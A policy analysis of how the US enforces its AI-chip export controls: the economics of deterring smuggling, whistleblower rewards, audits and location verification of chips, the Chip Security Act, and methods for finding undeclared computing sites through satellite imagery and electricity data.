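Epoch AI's 25 per cent is the share of smuggled computing power that has been publicly alleged, including in newspaper articles, so putting it straight into the formula would overstate the chance of punishment. After an allegation, prosecutors still have to identify the people responsible, charge them, get them into court, win, and collect any fine. Megaspeed accounts for almost 40 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and nobody has charged the company. If a third of detected smuggling ended in a real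 penalty, for example, the chance of punishment would be about 8 per cent, and the penalty would have to be 11 times the gain.

The detection rate also differs from the risk that any single shipment will be caught. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, all the earlier shipments they can trace count as detected, although each got through at the time. With a 5 per cent risk per shipment, a smuggler who makes 20 shipments has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A smuggler who plans to stop after two or three may not be very worried.

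Arms-control inspectors can sometimes set the chance of discovery in advance by deciding how many places to visit, as Parshall (2026) does for hidden AI sites in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. BIS cannot do this for smuggling because it does not know how many shipments there are. Smugglers do not know their chance of being caught either, so they are deterred by the risk they think they are taking. A well-publicised arrest can therefore deter others even if the real risk stays the same.

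### Fines and profits

Epoch AI's resale prices, one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, imply a gain of 50 to 100 per cent of the cost of the goods. The gain varies between deals. One broker on its list charged $230 million for chips that the manufacturer sells for about $180 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent, while another charged $103 million for about $50 million worth. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States. All these mark-ups overstate what any one person earns, because smugglers have to pay for brokers, shell companies and transport.

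In a case of this size, BIS can normally impose a civil fine of up to twice the transaction's value. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, suggested at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that penalties could begin at four times the value, according to New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). The table shows the fine at both multiples, using the manufacturer's price as the transaction's value.

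| Smuggler's mark-up | Chance of punishment needed with a fine of twice the value | With a fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 33% | 20% |

If the chance of paying a fine is 25 per cent, the present maximum fine would deter all but the most profitable deals in the table. If the chance is nearer 8 per cent, it would deter none of them, and even Peters's higher fine would deter only the least profitable.

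BIS has imposed the maximum penalty at least once. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to China worth $126 million (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). It was the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing a customer that BIS had put on the Entity List. Its compliance staff then used a legal test from import law to decide that the machines were no longer American.

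If Applied Materials kept half of the $126 million as profit, the fine was about four times its gain. A company that expected to keep the profit would be deterred only if it saw at least a 25 per cent chance of that fine. For a large public company the chance may well be that high, because it keeps detailed records, employs many people who could report it and cannot move out of reach. It also has much more to lose than the fine, including the trust of officials who decide on its future licences.

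Higher fines could also mean that BIS learns of fewer violations. Companies often report their own violations in return for lighter treatment. Bosch, the German engineering group, reported violations involving sensors and software for Huawei. It paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026, and the Justice Department declined to bring criminal charges. If fines for self-reported violations rise too far, more companies will keep quiet, a risk that Peters acknowledged. In the formula, doubling the fine achieves little if the chance of detection falls by half.

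The law gives companies some reason to avoid learning too much. Grunewald and Fist note that an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines on a company that did not know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In 2024, Senate subcommittee staff recommended treating a failure to investigate obvious warning signs as a "knowing" violation. This change might deter violations more than a larger maximum fine would, because sellers would find it harder to benefit from not asking questions.

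### Prison sentences and the size of BIS

Individuals can also go to prison. A Californian executive arrested over $300 million worth of servers faces up to 20 years, according to Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Federal judges rarely impose the maximum. The sentencing guidelines have long recommended roughly five to six and a half years, before adjustments, for a first offender who evades national-security export controls, and a guilty plea usually shortens that. Several years in prison are hard to value in money, but they may well deter a broker who earns a small commission on each deal more than any fine would.

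Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and that they respond less to a punishment that is years away. Most export-control investigations take years to develop, as a former prosecutor told Gerut, while a smuggler receives the profit within weeks. A conviction also doesn't bring back the chips, which may be close to obsolete by then.

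BIS has few staff to improve the odds of catching smugglers. Its enforcement budget was only $55 million in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist calculated that AI chip smugglers could probably spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. That ratio depends on their uncertain estimate of how many chips are smuggled. But they also estimated that the profits from three reported cases exceeded the whole enforcement budget, and that comparison does not depend on how much smuggling goes undetected.

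At the February hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers to carry out end-use checks abroad. According to the CNAS paper, one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which most of the chips in the largest alleged cases passed. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024.

Congress has started to increase funding, adding $44 million for fiscal year 2026 to a total budget of about $191 million and providing for new officers in Taiwan and Finland. For 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Miller & Chevalier expect would more than double the enforcement team.

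BIS already brings in more than it costs. It collected roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025. But one large settlement can dominate a year's total, and much of the money comes from companies that made mistakes or sold to the wrong customer, so the total is weak evidence of whether BIS is catching professional smugglers.

### People and governments that penalties miss

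All these calculations assume that penalties can be enforced against the offender. A trader in Shenzhen whom American prosecutors cannot arrest, and who has no money in American banks, risks losing little beyond the goods and the ability to travel. Grunewald and Fist observe that people outside American jurisdiction who smuggle American technology have rarely faced criminal or civil penalties.

Seizures can still hurt such a trader, who loses the price of any chips already paid for. But with a mark-up of 50 to 100 per cent, officers would have to seize between a third and a half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. No estimate of chip smuggling suggests that they seize close to that share.

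Penalties work better on the people the trader needs. Recent guilty pleas have come from people within reach of American courts, including the broker in the Super Micro case (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026) and a man who used a fake real estate office in Florida (Axelbank, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, 2026). If fewer Americans are willing to place false orders, the trader has to pay more for help or find another route. Fear of a fine also makes suppliers more careful. In one alleged plot that Gerut describes, a company's own compliance checks stopped a $170 million order.

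A government that wants a weapon is harder to deter, because it may value the goal far more than it fears any penalty. If it values success at 19 times the worst punishment it expects, the formula implies that penalties will deter it only if the chance of discovery is above 95 per cent. Penalties may slow such a programme, but to stop it the authorities have to make the goods physically unavailable or find the programme early enough to intervene.

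### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees and business partners can know about diversion long before investigators do, for example because a warehouse worker sees servers leave in unmarked boxes or an accountant sees money arrive from an unexpected country. If rewards persuaded enough of them to report it to raise the chance of punishment from 10 to 20 per cent, smugglers would have to worry about everyone they hire, and the penalty needed to deter them would fall from nine times the gain to four times.

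The main American proposal is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Under the US Senate version, a whistleblower whose information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the amount the government collects. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. Foreigners would be eligible, and people could report anonymously, although they might have to identify themselves to receive the money. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

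The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The programme has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade and has received reports from over 130 countries, according to an *Issue Brief* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Grunewald works. Research on whether the programme prevents offences is limited, but IAPS cites studies suggesting that it has reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred insider trading.

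A Treasury programme already rewards reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS encourages people to use it. But it pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so someone whose report led only to a civil fine from BIS would get nothing.

The bill's biggest weakness is that the reward comes out of the fine. An employee who exposes a small reseller in Malaysia may receive nothing, because BIS cannot collect from a company with no American assets. IAPS acknowledges this but argues that many important companies, such as the large server makers, do have a presence in the United States. The reward would therefore work better against companies that BIS can already punish than against the traders who are hardest to reach by other means. Congress could instead let BIS pay modest rewards from a general fund for information that leads to a seizure or an arrest.

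The bill also limits rewards for people who learn of a violation while handling legal problems or carrying out compliance audits for the offender, to stop them from using their position to collect a reward instead of fixing the problem. They can usually qualify only if they have reported the violation internally and waited 120 days. That is a long wait in this trade, because the Super Micro charges suggest that huge shipments can disappear within weeks. There are exceptions if the company is obstructing an investigation or if reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The second exception would suit securities fraud better than a shipment of chips, which harms national security and may make the company money.

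More reports would also mean more work for an agency already short of investigators. IAPS replies that insiders tend to bring documents and context, which can make a case quicker to investigate, and that BIS is hiring. This is plausible, but the 60-day deadline could still pull staff away from larger cases if many reports are weak.

Some insiders already come forward without a reward. After an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three men in 2025 over the suspected diversion of AI servers, according to IAPS. The reward programme would probably be worth its cost even if it produced only a few more such tips, since a single large fine can exceed BIS's annual budget.

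The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version a month earlier, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. The annual defence bill offered another way to pass it before the end of the year. A senior House Republican released that bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three measures on chips in it. One would require businesses to track their chips, but none of the three would introduce whistleblower rewards.

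## Checking where chips are after they are sold

Chip makers often do not know where their products are, so diversions can go unnoticed and unpunished. McGuire says Jensen Huang gave evasive answers when senators asked him in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

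There are five main ways to check on chips after a sale.

| Method | Cost | Who must cooperate | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | An officer's time and travel | Owner and host government | Equipment was in the building that day | The owner has time to prepare, or moves the goods afterwards |
| Random serial-number audit | Skilled work at each site | Owner and manufacturer | Few of the listed chips are missing | The auditor relies on the owner's list or on labels |
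| Register of owners | Low per chip, but needs constant updating | Every seller and later owner | Who is responsible for each chip | Owners report false or old information |
| Company attestation | Very low | The company that controls the chips | The company vouches for them | The company is mistaken or lying |
| Location verification | Servers and software, little per chip | Manufacturer and owner | The chip is within some distance of a server | Someone copies the chip's key, or the chip is offline |

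### End-use checks

In recent years, BIS has carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks annually across everything it controls, from aircraft parts to chips. Some happen before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery. The 11 export control officers abroad would each have to make about 90 to 140 checks a year to do them all, so embassy staff and visiting teams from the United States help.

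Officers need the host government's agreement to visit, so the owner usually knows they are coming. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges and joins the visit. A few days' notice is enough to bring in or remove equipment, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set out dummy servers. Even if a check is accurate, the company can ship its servers elsewhere the next day.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds the same weakness in the main American bill on tracking chips, which lists "periodic" audits as an acceptable method but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason.

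Cameras can monitor chips between inspectors' visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and then install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, so governments could start at once. But an owner with confidential work in the building is unlikely to accept a foreign government's cameras unless a treaty or licence requires them.

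### Serial-number audits

An auditor who only counts servers may count some borrowed from another company. Asking to see specific chips is safer. The manufacturer supplies the serial numbers of the chips it sold, the auditor picks some at random after arriving, and the owner has to produce those chips. Borrowed servers will fail this check because their chips have different serial numbers.

The auditor can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95 per cent chance of still being there, so the chance that all the chips in a sample of 60 are there is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. The sample therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 50 chips are missing, that chance falls to about 26 per cent.

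Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same reasoning to factories that make security hardware for AI chips. If someone has tampered with a thousand devices, inspectors who test one device in every thousand have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of those tampered with.

The number of chips that inspectors need to sample hardly grows with the size of the site. If 5 per cent of the chips were missing, a random sample of sixty would be almost as likely to reveal it in a data centre with 100,000 chips as in a much smaller one. Random audits can therefore detect a large diversion by checking few chips, but they are unlikely to catch a trader who sells a few at a time.

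Labels are weak evidence because people can peel them off. A better test is to switch the server on and have the chip identify itself by signing a random message with a secret key that only it holds. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre chips since the H100, so that customers can check that the hardware they are using is genuine. If a warehouse has no power to run the test, the auditor should record the chips as unconfirmed rather than present.

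The seller can require audits in the sales contract and hire a private firm to do them, which avoids asking a foreign government to admit American officials. The contract also has to specify who chooses the auditor and what happens if the owner refuses entry.

### Registers and attestations

An audit depends on an accurate list of who owns the chips, and the manufacturer's list may name only the first customer. A register would also record later owners. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres to support a future agreement on AI.

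Congress has considered a national version. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current end user of every exported AI chip, and to demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes them. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. That seems right, because a chip missing from an incomplete register might be one that nobody had to report. The cost should be manageable, since companies sell far fewer AI chips each year than cars, which governments already register.

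A register makes some lies easier to catch, though it cannot stop people from lying. Two companies cannot both claim the same chip, and an owner who reports a sale has to name a buyer whom officials can question. Scrapped chips are a harder problem, because an owner can report a working chip as broken. The authorities could require owners to return dead chips or prove that they have destroyed them.

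An attestation is a company's signed statement that it still has its chips. Huizenga's text would accept one from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Attestations suit the large American cloud companies, which run their own data centres and would risk export penalties if they lied. The same statement from a new company with few assets would be much weaker evidence, so how well attestations work depends heavily on which foreign firms Commerce trusts.

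### How location verification works

Each check has four steps.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has on record. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
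4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most about 100 km from the server for each millisecond of round-trip time. A radio link can be faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 km per millisecond. The strict limit is therefore 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

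Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 km away if the signal travelled by fibre, and at most 600 km away however it travelled. The table shows the fastest possible replies from four places, calculated from straight-line distances.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
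| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

A reply in 4 milliseconds could have come from Singapore, Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur or part of Indonesia, but not from Shenzhen or Hainan.

Real replies are slower than those in the table, because cables do not run straight, and network equipment and the chip's signature add time. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 8 milliseconds to reply, the strict limit on its distance is 1,200 km, which still rules out Shenzhen and Hainan. Any delay, including one the owner adds, can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The owner cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

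A slow reply from a chip does not prove that it was diverted. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a building in Singapore with a bad connection.

Neighbouring places are hard to tell apart because their reply times differ so little. Moving a chip from central Singapore to Johor Bahru adds about a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary network traffic can cause more variation than that. Extra servers help over longer distances. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 km, and so not in Singapore. But no realistic number of servers could show which of two companies in the same building has the chip.

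Chips near the Chinese border are the hardest to check. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a server in the city would need a chip's reply in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip has been moved across the border. That leaves the chip very little time to sign the reply.

A chip that passes a location check may still be used by a forbidden customer who rents it from abroad. The check also doesn't show what the chip computes, which has to be found out separately.

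### Why the key needs protection

If someone copies the secret key of a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore can use it to sign challenges meant for the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security problem with the method. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, which would add at least 17 milliseconds.

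The key is hard to protect because the person most likely to want it owns the chip and can take it apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to break it. If a laboratory needs a week to extract each key, a dealer with 5,000 smuggled chips will probably not bother, but a government that wants a few hundred might. A software flaw that exposed thousands of keys at once would be much more serious. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would estimate the cost of defeating the checks at scale, which is more useful than asking whether anyone can defeat them at all.

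### What a missing reply means

If a chip does not respond to a location check, that only means its location is unconfirmed. The chip may be in Shenzhen with no internet connection, or it may be broken, in storage, behind a strict firewall or in a laboratory that keeps its computers offline for security.

Inspectors can still learn something from the number of silent chips. If 2 per cent of honestly owned chips were silent at any time, an inspector would expect about 200 in a data centre with 10,000. If 3,000 stopped answering in the same month, the inspector would have reason to ask the owner why. Officials would have to learn the normal rate from experience, and it would probably be higher for banks and government laboratories than for cloud companies.

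Smugglers can keep their chips offline, so location verification will rarely find a diverted chip by itself. It is mainly useful because honest owners can easily show that their chips are where they should be. BIS can then send its few officers to buyers whose chips have stopped reporting their location, instead of spreading about a thousand visits a year across all buyers.

For this to work, BIS has to know which chips are not responding to checks. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, said that the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails to rule out that a chip has been diverted. Huizenga's June text says only that the rule "may include" this duty. The change weakens the bill significantly, because failed checks are the main warning the system can give.

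### The Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because Fleet Intelligence is optional, a company that plans to divert its chips can choose not to install it.

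The Chip Security Act would require some check on where exported data-centre AI chips end up. Huizenga's text would let Commerce choose among on-site audits, company attestations, timed messages that check a chip's location, and other methods that give "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a forbidden country. The rules could differ by region and buyer. For example, an American cloud company might only have to sign a statement, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept timed messages.

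The bill has become more flexible since May 2025, and its deadlines have grown longer. The original version gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year and added audits and company statements as alternatives. The June 2026 text would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would have to start by the end of 2027.

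Commerce would also have up to two years to assess whether stronger methods were necessary, and up to two more to require them. Rehman points out that improved checks might not become compulsory for about four years, though Commerce could move faster. It could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

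The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad could stay where they were without any new mechanism, although Commerce could still check their location and ownership. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved would be largely unaffected.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to attach it on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

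The defence bill released on 8 December takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill's deadlines and options may differ from those in the June text. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. Some form of tracking requirement will probably become law.

### The industry's objections

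In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

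Foster's account is plausible, because the basic method needs only a key in the chip, some software and a network of servers. But even if Nvidia can build such a system, it may not be able to guarantee that it would withstand a skilled attacker. The association has a stronger case if it means that nobody has tested the method against smugglers on a large scale. That is a reason to start with a trial on some exports, and the bill's year of preparation leaves time for one.

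Some industry groups also fear that tracking would put off foreign customers. The companies that support the bill dispute this, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that reliable tracking would make it safer to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would be asked to consider looser export controls for chips with these mechanisms. If BIS used the checks to grant licences more quickly in the five countries covered by its November rule, many buyers might accept tracking to avoid a long wait.

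### Back doors and kill switches

China objects on security grounds as well as trade grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking chips. A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that adding one would help hackers. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

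Any country that buys security hardware from a rival can reasonably worry about hidden access, although the Chinese government also has an interest in discrediting a system meant to find chips smuggled into China. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They also warn that a customer may struggle to spot a subtle flaw by examining a finished design.

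One reply is to limit what the system can do. A location check needs the chip to sign a number, but it does not need access to the customer's data or control of the chip. It can reveal only a rough location. Publishing the software would let customers check part of this. Aarne and Petrie suggest going further for an international agreement. Rival countries could design the security components together, or each side could supply its own set and the two sets would have to agree.

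Locating a chip is different from disabling it, but much of the argument confuses the two. A location check produces evidence, and officials then decide what to do. Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area, while a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely. The original Chip Security Act asked Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June 2026 text drops this and says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, or location verification that involves physical changes to the chip. That wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring these measures under other legal powers, which may be one reason suspicion remains.

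Mistakes also do much more harm when a system can disable chips. If a location check wrongly flags a data centre, the owner has to answer some questions, but a kill switch triggered by mistake might shut down the computers of a hospital or a bank. A hacker who stole the means to send the command could also turn off thousands of chips at once.

Disabling a smuggled chip takes computing power away from the smuggler, which a location check cannot do. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If the chip also needed regular renewals to keep running, a smuggler could no longer avoid the control by staying offline. But laboratories that keep their computers offline for good reasons would need another way to renew, and every foreign buyer would depend on whoever issued the licences.

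## Finding computing sites that nobody has declared

Audits and location checks only cover chips that are on a list. If a company or government keeps its chips off every list, investigators have to search for the site. This matters most for proposed international agreements to limit AI development, because a country could declare most of its data centres and train a forbidden model in a secret one. The same search could show where smuggled chips have gone.

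Investigators can count the chips that factories have made and work out how many are missing. They can look for unusual buildings in satellite images and unusual customers in electricity records. They can also find people who know about an undeclared site and are willing to talk.

### Counting the chips

So few factories make advanced AI chips that outsiders can estimate total production fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

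That million is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, but not a very useful one. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and a site that size would be almost impossible to conceal. But the missing chips could be spread across many smaller sites.

A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million. More than 12 million others had a known owner but no identified address. These figures make the gap look worse than it is, because Epoch AI catalogued only large sites it could confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask the big cloud companies for the addresses of their sites.

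Small errors in the count are a more serious difficulty. An error of 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips, enough to fill 20 data centres with 10,000 each. An error that large could easily come from chips that failed in testing, broke in use or changed hands without anyone updating a record. An investigator who found 200,000 chips missing could not tell from the accounts whether someone had hidden them or thrown them away.

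### What satellite images show

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore suspicious.

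Smaller sites don't have this distinguishing feature, and their electricity use is less unusual too.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Who else uses that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Thousands of data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
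| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size American businesses |

The ten-megawatt limit comes largely from a test by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above ten megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. With only four small sites, chance could explain the result, since a program that could find 40 per cent of such sites would still miss four in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The test is good evidence that satellites can find large sites but weak evidence about where the limit lies. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their ten-megawatt figure relies on this one analysis.

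They conclude that observers can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. If someone has, observers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The range is very uncertain because little published research covers deliberate concealment and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those publicly known.

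Other sensors help only a little. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby first. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty and find that such sites would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

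### Training spread over many small sites

Satellite searches work for AI because developers have had to keep their chips together. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after each batch of data to keep working on the same version of the model, which takes extremely fast connections. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that large training runs could in theory use connections slower than 100 megabits a second, about the speed of home broadband. Connections in a modern data centre are at least 4,000 times as fast.

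Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's draft treaty would make owners register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman modelled a developer who keeps every site below that limit. Each site would be about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

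Regulators often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Rahman estimates that the hardware to exceed that limit at unregistered sites would cost $1.6 million. A run of 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations, would take 34 sites and $31 million. A run of 10²⁶, the threshold in a California law, would take more than 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

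Costs rise this steeply partly because the copies of the model diverge when many sites train separately. Each site also has limited memory, so it has to train a fairly small model for much longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Training methods have improved since then, so the hidden model would be considerably more capable than GPT-4. Even so, this figure is hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models.

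The results for small runs are better supported than those for large ones. The largest published run of this kind reached 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about half of the draft treaty's limit but only about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The larger scenarios extrapolate these estimates to thousands of copies, and also assume that the developer has enough training data and can keep the operation secret for up to two years.

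Distributed training makes enforcement harder even after an inspector has found a site. Rahman points out that a regulator who discovers one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. Training across several sites is also not suspicious in itself. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, discuss it as a way for Europe to train frontier models even though no single European site has enough power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training could become harder to detect and shut down as more runs use several clusters or rely on computing power contributed by a community.

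A developer might not need its own hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. It warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the physical signs of frontier training could erode within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, and that this is unrealistic at best. That argument goes too far while so few factories can make the chips, but it is a fair objection to any rule that relies on finding large buildings.

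### Looking for the electricity

A site too small for satellites to find still uses a lot of electricity for an ordinary building. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or about 26 with cooling. That is as much as 20 typical American households use, so the site would stand out immediately on a home's electricity meter.

About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of them use far more electricity when they are open than when they are closed, while a training site runs day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had almost constant demand in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check.

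Utilities have already found hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police records of seized equipment that about 4,000 sites were stealing electricity at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the province's electricity company, installed smart meters and analysed the data. It later also compared the electricity entering each local power line with the total recorded by the customers' meters on that line. The company says the smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

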